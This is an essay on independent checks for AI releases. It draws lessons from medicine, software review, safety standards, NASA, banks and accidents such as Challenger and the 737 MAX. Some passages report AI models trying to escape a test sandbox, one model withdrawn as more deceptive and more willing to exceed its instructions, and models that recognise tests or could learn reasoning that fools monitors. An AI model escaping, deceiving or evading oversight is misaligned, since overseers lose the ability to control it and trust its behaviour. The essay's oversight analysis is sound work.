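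Like the crews on aircraft carriers, screening readers get constant practice and fairly quick feedback, which reviewers of AI releases lack.

### Experienced doctors and patient deaths

Studies of doctors suggest that experience does not steadily improve judgement. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 62 studies. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in 32 of them and better on every measure in only one. However, many of the studies measured knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, which favours recent graduates. A doctor who departs from a guideline for a good reason would also score badly.

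Death rates are a more convincing measure. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) used records of about 737,000 admissions. They studied hospitalists, who treat whoever is on the ward during their shift, so that older doctors wouldn't attract sicker patients. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or older.

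This difference disappeared among doctors who treated large numbers of patients. The most natural explanation is that regular practice keeps skills current, although doctors who remain good at the work may also choose to do more of it. Older doctors had also trained in a different era, so the comparison can't separate ageing from outdated training. The result doesn't hold for all medical work, since a later study by Tsugawa and colleagues found slightly lower death rates for older surgeons.

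None of these doctors was checking a colleague's decision, so the evidence applies only indirectly to sign-offs. But it fits the audit experiments, in which recent hands-on work helped people find errors. An AI company choosing a reviewer should probably ask how many evaluations the person has examined in the past year before asking how long they have worked in the field.

### Approval boards in software companies

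Software teams change their products so often that they can compare many approval decisions. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade about how they work and how often their changes fail. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report from the early results that teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'.

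Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process, performed better than teams that needed outside approval. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures. It recommended peer review during development, supported by automated tests that detect and block bad changes early.

A survey can't show that the boards caused the delays. Banks and companies with a history of serious failures are more likely to set up a board, and they often have old, fragile systems that would slow them down anyway. If their changes are riskier, an ordinary failure rate could mean that the board is preventing failures. The same respondents described the approval process and estimated the results, so those who disliked the board may have been more negative about both.

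DORA's measure of failure is also a poor match for AI safety, because it counts changes that degrade a service and need a repair, which are usually frequent and quickly visible. A board could prevent one disaster in ten years without affecting that number. Still, DORA's results give good reason to doubt the value of a distant committee that reads a summary and has never seen the code. They are much weaker evidence against an independent specialist who examines the code and runs the tests.

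### When AI writes most of the code

DORA's preferred alternative, review by a colleague, depends on colleagues having time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

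The company roughly reached its goal after ten months, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
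|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew so much, these shares imply roughly nine times as many pull requests a month with no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Approving without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a small, sound change may not need any. But the pull requests were getting larger, so reviewers were unlikely to have had less to discuss.

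The company did not see an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may never have prevented many failures of this kind. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and He and colleagues warn that both measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

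These results come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. It sells customer-support software, so someone usually complains about a bad change. A change that weakens a filter for dangerous requests might produce no complaints, and the people who benefit from it would have good reason to keep quiet. A low rate of reversals would therefore be weak evidence that such changes were safe.

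He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for how thoroughly people review the others, and track which code people no longer look at. For an AI developer, the first step is probably to list the filters, monitors, access limits and test environments that nobody may change until a person with enough time has examined the code. Without that list, the busiest reviewers may end up deciding which changes need close review.

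## Verification rules in safety-critical industries and how far they fit AI

Nuclear facilities already work from lists of this kind. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants and several research reactors. In guidance on assessing its facilities, DOE (1996) expects a verification programme to name the components it covers, define when a second person must verify them, and prescribe the method. NASA, carmakers, banks and oil companies follow rules with a similar purpose. AI developers could copy a good deal from these rules, but some of the assumptions behind them about the system under review don't hold for a language model.

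### Three ways to check a valve

DOE's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes three ways in which a second person can check an operator's work:

- In independent verification, one operator sets a valve and leaves. A second operator comes later, alone, and works out from the valve itself what position it is in.
- In concurrent verification, both operators stand at the valve. Each confirms separately that it is the right valve and the right action before anyone touches it, and both confirm the result.
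- In peer checking, the operator explains what he is about to do, and a colleague watches and speaks up if it looks wrong.

The choice between concurrent verification and a later check depends largely on how quickly a mistake does harm. If a valve in the wrong position would cause trouble only when a backup pump starts, a check later in the shift is soon enough. If opening the wrong valve would immediately injure someone, both operators need to be present before it is opened. Plants also use concurrent verification where a later check would disturb the setting. For example, checking that a valve is open by exactly three turns requires closing it and counting the turns.

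Concurrent verification is less than fully independent by Swain and Guttmann's criteria, since the two operators follow the same procedure in the same place at the same time. Plants accept this because a more independent check an hour later couldn't undo the damage from an error.

Two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, as DOE (1993) notes in its guide to independent verification, but a wrong drawing or a badly labelled valve can mislead both.

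All three methods need a written description of the correct state, which DOE calls "established operational criteria". An AI company can write one for much of what surrounds a model, including which version of the weights should be running, which filters should be on, and whether a test environment should have a route to the internet. Some of these checks are easier than checking a valve. A program can compute a short fingerprint of the approved file and of the deployed file, and if the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. To check a test environment, the verifier should try to reach the internet from inside it, because the configuration, like the first operator's notes, may not match the actual state.

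A verifier can confirm this way that the approved filter is running, but she can't look up how the model should respond to every possible request, because nobody has written that down.

Concurrent verification is harder to copy because AI agents act too fast for a person to approve each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an automated substitute, in which software monitors the model's activity during training and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a critical security boundary is at stake, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping when in doubt is the right default, but this monitor may alert staff only after an agent has acted, whereas the second operator at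 a valve speaks up before the first operator turns it.

### A different person, department or organisation

Engineers use the term functional safety for systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a controller that shuts off gas when pressure rises. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems of this kind, gives each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A function that has to act only occasionally must fail less than once in ten demands at level 1 and less than once in 10,000 at level 4.

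ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles, with levels from A to D. Engineers set the level according to how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the relevant driving situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A brake fault is rated D if it could kill people in everyday traffic and no one would have much chance of preventing the harm.

In both standards, the level determines how independent the final safety assessor must be. The two scales aren't equivalent, so the rows below show only how the requirements rise.

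| Level | Assessor under IEC 61508 | Assessor under ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | An independent person | No assessment required |
| 2 or B | An independent person, or an independent department for novel or complex work | A different person, as a recommendation |
| 3 or C | An independent department, or an independent organisation for novel or complex work | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
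| 4 or D | An independent organisation | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority |

Under IEC 61508, an independent organisation can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources. A large AI developer could therefore create one internally, though its staff would still have an interest in the company's success.

ISO 26262 also requires a reviewer with the highest degree of independence to check the analysis that assigns the levels, whatever level it assigns. Otherwise, a team that underrated a hazard would escape the stricter checks that a higher level requires. AI developers have the same problem when they rely on the person editing a system prompt to notice that the edit matters.

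Matching a checker's independence to the severity of the possible harm transfers well to AI because it doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. At safety integrity levels 2 and 3, IEC 61508 calls for the stricter independence option when the developers lack experience with similar designs or the technology is new. At least one of these conditions would apply to almost every frontier model.

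OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would probably not qualify to assess releases under the car industry's highest standard, because the leadership that decides on a release also appoints the group's members. OpenAI has also moved its safety staff closer to the work they assess. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a Wired report, the company decided in July that its safety teams would report to a vice president over both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety work needs an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This is a good reason to have safety specialists in the research teams, where they can fix a problem before it reaches a release file, but someone else should still do the final assessment.

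Other parts of IEC 61508 fit AI less well. Engineers can't establish by testing alone that software is reliable enough for the higher levels, so the standard also calls for stricter development methods at each higher level, such as tracing every requirement to the code that meets it. Nobody can yet trace a sentence in a model's guidelines to particular weights.

### Separate money and a route for dissent at NASA

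NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program examines the software of the agency's most important missions. Verification means checking whether developers built the software according to its requirements, and validation means checking whether it meets the mission's needs. The analysts examine whether the software will do what it should and avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something else goes wrong.

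NASA requires these analysts to be independent in three ways. They form their own understanding of the problem instead of relying on the developers' account. They choose what to examine and report their findings without needing the project's permission. Someone outside the project controls their budget, so a project manager can't save money by shrinking the review.

NASA also separates technical approval from responsibility for cost and schedule. Engineers who hold "technical authority" report through a different chain of command from the project manager. If a mission would leave people at risk, the manager can formally accept that risk and go ahead only after the technical authority agrees that it is acceptable and the people who would bear it, or their representatives, consent.

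The technical authority would be fairly easy to copy. An AI company could appoint a senior engineer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date, and require that engineer's agreement for every release. The consent requirement has no real equivalent, because a developer can't ask the millions of people a dangerous model might harm the way NASA can ask a crew of four. Only a government could plausibly consent on their behalf.

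NASA employees who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The two sides then write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. It goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. The joint document is the procedure's best feature, since senior managers get the objection in the objector's own words and can see which facts are undisputed. It also makes objecting a normal part of work, which might help people like the many in the experiments who noticed a senior's mistake and kept quiet.

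A dispute at OpenAI shows why the route for raising concerns matters. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni shortly before October 9, 2026. OpenAI says they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three warned in an open letter to the board and the company's safety bodies that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the breach. But a formal dissent procedure can define in advance what a written dissent may contain and who may read it, so staff don't have to guess whether raising a concern will count as a leak.

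NASA's software analysis would only partly transfer to AI. The analysts compare software with detailed requirements for a particular mission. A general-purpose model has no such requirements, because its developer doesn't know most of what customers will use it for.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on checking these models for 15 years, until three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026.

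The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts with enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The last requirement is easy to neglect. Junior evaluators at an AI company may have the knowledge and independence, but they can't challenge a release effectively if executives are free to ignore them.

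The developers first write down the model's purpose and test the model. Validators then examine the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests, and compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a bank's model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did, the validators would know that the model needs attention, even if they had found nothing wrong with its design. After approval, the bank continues to monitor the model. Internal auditors generally check whether the validation is rigorous, without repeating it.

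Banks normally validate a model before first using it. In urgent cases, they may use it earlier if they tell the people affected about its limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. AI developers need a similar exception for repairing a broken safeguard when waiting could be more dangerous than acting.

The guidance also warns that several models can fail together if they share assumptions, data or methods. This applies to a developer that uses versions of one language model as its filter, monitor and automated reviewer.

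US bank regulators put less weight on organisational structure than IEC 61508 does. According to their guidance, the quality of validation depends on the review's rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. The medical trials give this some support, since nurses' second checkers often added little. But a rigorous reviewer who reports to the head of the project can lose an argument for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An outsider can also verify a reporting line much more easily than rigour, which is a practical reason to require both.

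Bank validators have a great advantage because they can wait a few years and see which of thousands of loans defaulted. But a developer that predicts its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon learns almost nothing from a year without an attack, because such attacks would be very rare even if the prediction were wrong.

The regulators declined to apply the new guidance to generative AI and agents, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, says the regulators will ask for information about banks' use of these systems. For now, each bank has to work out suitable controls for them.

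The guidance has become narrower in other ways. The consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 version set no size threshold, whereas regulators expect the new one to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators don't enforce the guidance and haven't extended it to AI of this kind, which weakens the case for citing banking as a model of mandatory independent checks for AI.

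### Safety cases

Under a safety case regime, a company must argue that its system is safe enough, and a reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, so the review is binding.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a safety case for releasing a model to 200 vetted customers doesn't carry over to a public launch of the same model.

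A simple case for a filter might start with the claim that a model won't substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer could support it with four narrower claims:

- The filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests in tests.
- The testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would.
- The deployed filter is the one they tested.
- The company will find and fix new ways around it before anyone can use them to cause serious harm.

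A reviewer examines each of the four claims and also asks whether the main claim could be false even if all four were true. For example, an attacker might steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

Breaking the argument up also prevents a general impression of safety from hiding accumulated doubt. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four claims and her doubts are independent, she should be only about 66% confident (0.9⁴) that all four are true, though an executive who reads four favourable paragraphs might well feel surer. The correct figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how the doubts are related.

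*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards as development, so an executive could ask for a safety case well before a release.

OpenAI applied the idea to training in September 2026. Its post covers technical safeguards, operational guidelines and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

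Several of the technical guidelines would give an independent checker better evidence. OpenAI recommends keeping unalterable records of what agents did. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further work. The automated graders that reward a model during training shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to produce harmless-looking reasoning that defeats the monitors.

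The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the operational guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff should record dissents as pre-mortems, imagining that the run has gone badly and explaining why. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist should all approve the run. This is an improvement on a decision by one executive, and the recorded dissents let approvers read the case against the run alongside the case for it.

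Mowshowitz objects that the approvers all come from one level of management. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He worries that a case built by listing dangers will leave out the important one. He also wants the company to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would prove a sufficiently advanced model safe.

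By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. It had also added a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company, to check whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine some of the relevant claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the plan for Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These questions are specific enough for Apollo to find a claim false. OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing" its safety cases, which gives Apollo a much weaker role than the British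 regulator, which can reject an operator's whole argument.

### What a test of a model can establish

A checker can verify a valve's position with a single look because the valve stays where the operator left it, but a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same task. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, the probability of seeing at least one attempt is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%, in 50 runs and about 95% in 200. If a checker repeats only a handful of the developer's tests and sees no escape attempts, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't make them.

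Showing that a failure is rarer takes many more tests. The level 4 threshold in IEC 61508 is less than one failure in 10,000 runs, and a tester needs about 30,000 runs in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system meets it. Automated testing makes that many runs feasible, but the result holds only for situations like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Most machines do, but Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Language models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, so evidence from ordinary use, such as Apollo's examination of models at work inside OpenAI, is especially valuable.

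Safety engineers usually begin with a list of ways a system can fail, often based on decades of accidents and near misses. AI developers have a much shorter record. They should add to their list after every incident, but reviewers also need time to explore the model without a script, and they should report how much of their time they spent doing this.

Frontier models also change quickly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, then withdrew it because internal tests found it was more deceptive and more willing to exceed its instructions. A reviewer who needs six months for a full assessment would finish after the company had replaced the model. Some evidence, such as that on a data centre's security, can carry over if the reviewer confirms that the security hasn't changed, but tests of the model's behaviour need repeating.

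### The case for borrowing and the case against

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he argues that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. He thinks learning from problems after release guarantees periodic failures, and he wants AI companies to hire safety experts from these industries. OpenAI says it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

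Robinson's experience makes his criticism of the pace of launches hard to dismiss. But the nuclear and airline industries learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and the redundant parts in plants and aircraft protect against failures that engineers mostly understand. Robinson accepts part of this, since he calls for new science on how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

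OpenAI itself raises the main technical objection, which is that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of a model's risk. But a separate budget for reviewers, a dissent procedure and a check on the deployed version don't depend on predicting how the model will behave, so the objection is a weak reason to delay them.

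Another objection applies to safety cases in every industry. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the 1986 study of independent programs, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. A company can reduce this bias by having a second team, with the same access to the evidence, write the case that the system is unsafe. That team should start from the raw results, not from the first team's finished argument.

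A demanding procedure can make a weak judgement look authoritative. Fifty pages of claims and evidence may impress a board more than a two-page memo, even if both rest on the same few tests. Reviewers should therefore be free to conclude that the evidence can't settle the question. The company needs to decide beforehand whether that conclusion stops the release, as it should when the risk is severe and irreversible.

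### An illustration with four decisions

In the following example, an invented AI developer grades its decisions by severity and reversibility. No standard prescribes these grades. Severity is the worst harm that a mistake could realistically cause, and reversibility is how much of that harm the developer could undo.

| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a system prompt that changes the tone of answers | Low | Minutes to restore the old text | A colleague reads the edit, and automated tests run before it takes effect |
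| Loosening a filter for dangerous biology questions | High | The filter can return in minutes, but the company can't recall answers it has given | A specialist from another department must agree, and a second engineer verifies the deployed filter |
| Start of a large reinforcement-learning run | High to extreme | Staff can stop the run, but not undo what an escaped agent has done | Specialists outside the research department must accept a safety case, and monitors can stop the run |
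| Public release of a more capable model through the company's own servers | Extreme | The company can withdraw access, but not the harm or knowledge already spread | An outside organisation examines the evidence and the deployed system, with power to delay the release |

The prompt edit belongs in the first row only if it really concerns tone. An edit that tells the model to stop refusing certain questions has the same effect as loosening a filter and needs the same check. An automated rule could send every edit that touches safety instructions to the second row. Someone outside the product team could regularly review a sample of the other edits to see whether staff are grading them correctly.

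The specialist should receive the filter's test results before the product team's recommendation. In an emergency, an engineer could tighten a filter immediately with a colleague watching, and the specialist could review the change the next day, much as banks use a model before validation when the need is urgent. The company shouldn't allow this exception for loosening a filter.

A large training run is hard to review because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI dealt with this in August 2026 by holding off on its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models. The reviewers in this example would ask for the same kind of evidence and approve the run only up to a certain point. The developer would need another approval to continue past that point or give the model new tools.

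If the company published the weights instead of running the model on its own servers, it could never withdraw them. The outside organisation's agreement should therefore be a strict condition of release, and the tests should assume that someone will remove every safeguard.

Grading also keeps the workload manageable. Suppose that each year the company checks 2,000 prompt edits for 15 minutes each, 100 filter changes for eight hours each, ten large training runs for 100 hours each and six public releases for 400 hours each. That adds up to 4,700 hours, or the work of about three full-time reviewers. Giving every decision the 400-hour check would take more than 500 people, most of whom would be reviewing prompt edits, such as changes to a chatbot's tone.

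## Accidents in which an independent check existed and failed

A company can adopt all of these rules and still have a check that fails. NASA, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US aviation regulator all had formal checks before the loss of two space shuttles, a military aircraft and two airliners. Official inquiries, often drawing on sworn testimony and internal documents, later worked out what the checkers had seen and who had listened to them.

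### Challenger: the contractor withdraws its objection

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

Before each flight, readiness reviews went through four levels, from the contractors' written certification up to the head of NASA's space flight office. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) found that staff had followed this procedure, but none of the paperwork mentioned the O-ring problems. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, it also imposed a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence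 Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Officials at the top two review levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The evening before Challenger's launch, when the forecast was about 26°F, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said on a conference call that he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and if its managers had repeated their objection, NASA would probably have postponed the flight.

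The managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot from earlier flights. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation not to launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody answered.

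Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff had tried to prove that the motor would fail. They couldn't, and more courage would not have helped. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out during the hearings that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

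Boisjoly also had no figures to support his concern, and someone on the call objected that soot had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Stronger evidence was available. The Commission found that managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. When it added the undamaged flights, all four flights with O-rings below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the 65°F cutoff after seeing the results. But a checker with the full list of flights could have made the comparison in an hour.

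Thiokol's engineers had seen the evidence and formed their own view before hearing NASA's. Their check failed because their managers controlled the veto and NASA was a major customer. The Commission concluded that the managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate NASA. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

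NASA also had its own safety staff, but no one thought to invite them to the call. Later that night, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to warn him that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered that issue resolved at his own level. An AI company could prevent this by sending every written objection to the final approver, including those that someone lower down considers settled.

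### Columbia: safety staff who depended on the programme

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The damage let hot gas into the wing on re-entry 16 days later, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem.

During Columbia's final mission, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing from outside NASA, but managers didn't pursue them. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch in 1986. The Columbia engineers were in an even worse position because they had to show there was a danger before they could get the pictures they needed to check for one.

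Safety staff attended the meetings but raised little objection. The Board wrote that when they did not speak up, they could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their stated job. It put much of the blame on their position in the organisation. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so the people whose work they reviewed nearly always knew more than they did. Even if they had asked more questions, they would have had to rely on the programme for the answers.

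The Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would take over several of the programme's powers. It would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the programme's safety staff, with its own resources. NASA's present system of technical authority grew out of these proposals.

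Control of waivers is probably the most useful of these powers for AI developers to copy. Graham Warwick, reporting on the findings, quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." An executive responsible for a model's launch date shouldn't be able to waive a safety threshold alone, even once. Six waivers in a row, as with the O-rings, amount to a new threshold that nobody has formally approved.

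### Nimrod XV230: an adviser who didn't read the reports

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. After leading a two-year inquiry, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct.

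The safety case for the Nimrod, prepared between 2001 and 2005, should have identified this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, listed as H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team hadn't read them carefully either, and later rated H73 as "tolerable".

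QinetiQ was a separate company from both BAE and the ministry, but its customer was the project team, which gave it some reason to be agreeable. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Its main failure, though, was that it formed no judgement of its own. More access wouldn't have helped, because QinetiQ didn't read the reports. Requiring it to list every open hazard on the sign-off form might have helped, because it would have had to read the reports to fill in the form.

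Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed because the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling dated only from about 1989, and the RAF used the aircraft much more heavily from the late 1990s. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". AI developers can make a similar mistake if they treat a year of harmless chatbot use as evidence that the same model will be safe with new tools.

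In a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave warned organisations that outsource work not to outsource their thinking too. He recommended that organisations write their own short "risk cases" and that regulation and auditing be thoroughly independent. These recommendations complement each other because writing the case forces the people who run a system to understand its dangers, while an outsider is better placed to judge whether they have been too generous to themselves.

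The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority, according to his statement that December. GovConWire (2010) reports that QinetiQ commissioned a review of the criticisms and created the post of Group Safety Director. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Investigators took photographs and recovered recording equipment, but they had to cut short their work at the crash site because enemy forces were present, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. This supports BAE's point about the physical cause, but it doesn't affect the question of whether QinetiQ read the reports.

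### Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator with an incomplete picture

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the design, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Delegation helps because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft far better than a small government office can. But the FAA then depends on these employees to tell it when something important changes.

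MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated key certification documents to reflect such changes. Separate groups within the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to independently assess whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

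The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing staff had planned in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed. Others in that role knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic, but the FAA apparently never heard about it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in that role who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

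The committee's Democratic majority wrote this report. A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation had reached a less harsh conclusion in January 2020, judging that the certification system was effective overall and that delegation should continue. The two positions are partly compatible, since a system can work well for thousands of routine approvals and still fail on an unusual change. The FAA was independent and had the power to stop the aircraft, but it lacked the information it needed. Much of that information was known to the employees who did delegated work on the FAA's behalf while being paid by Boeing.

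Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and to review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their approval. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them, including through salary and furlough decisions.

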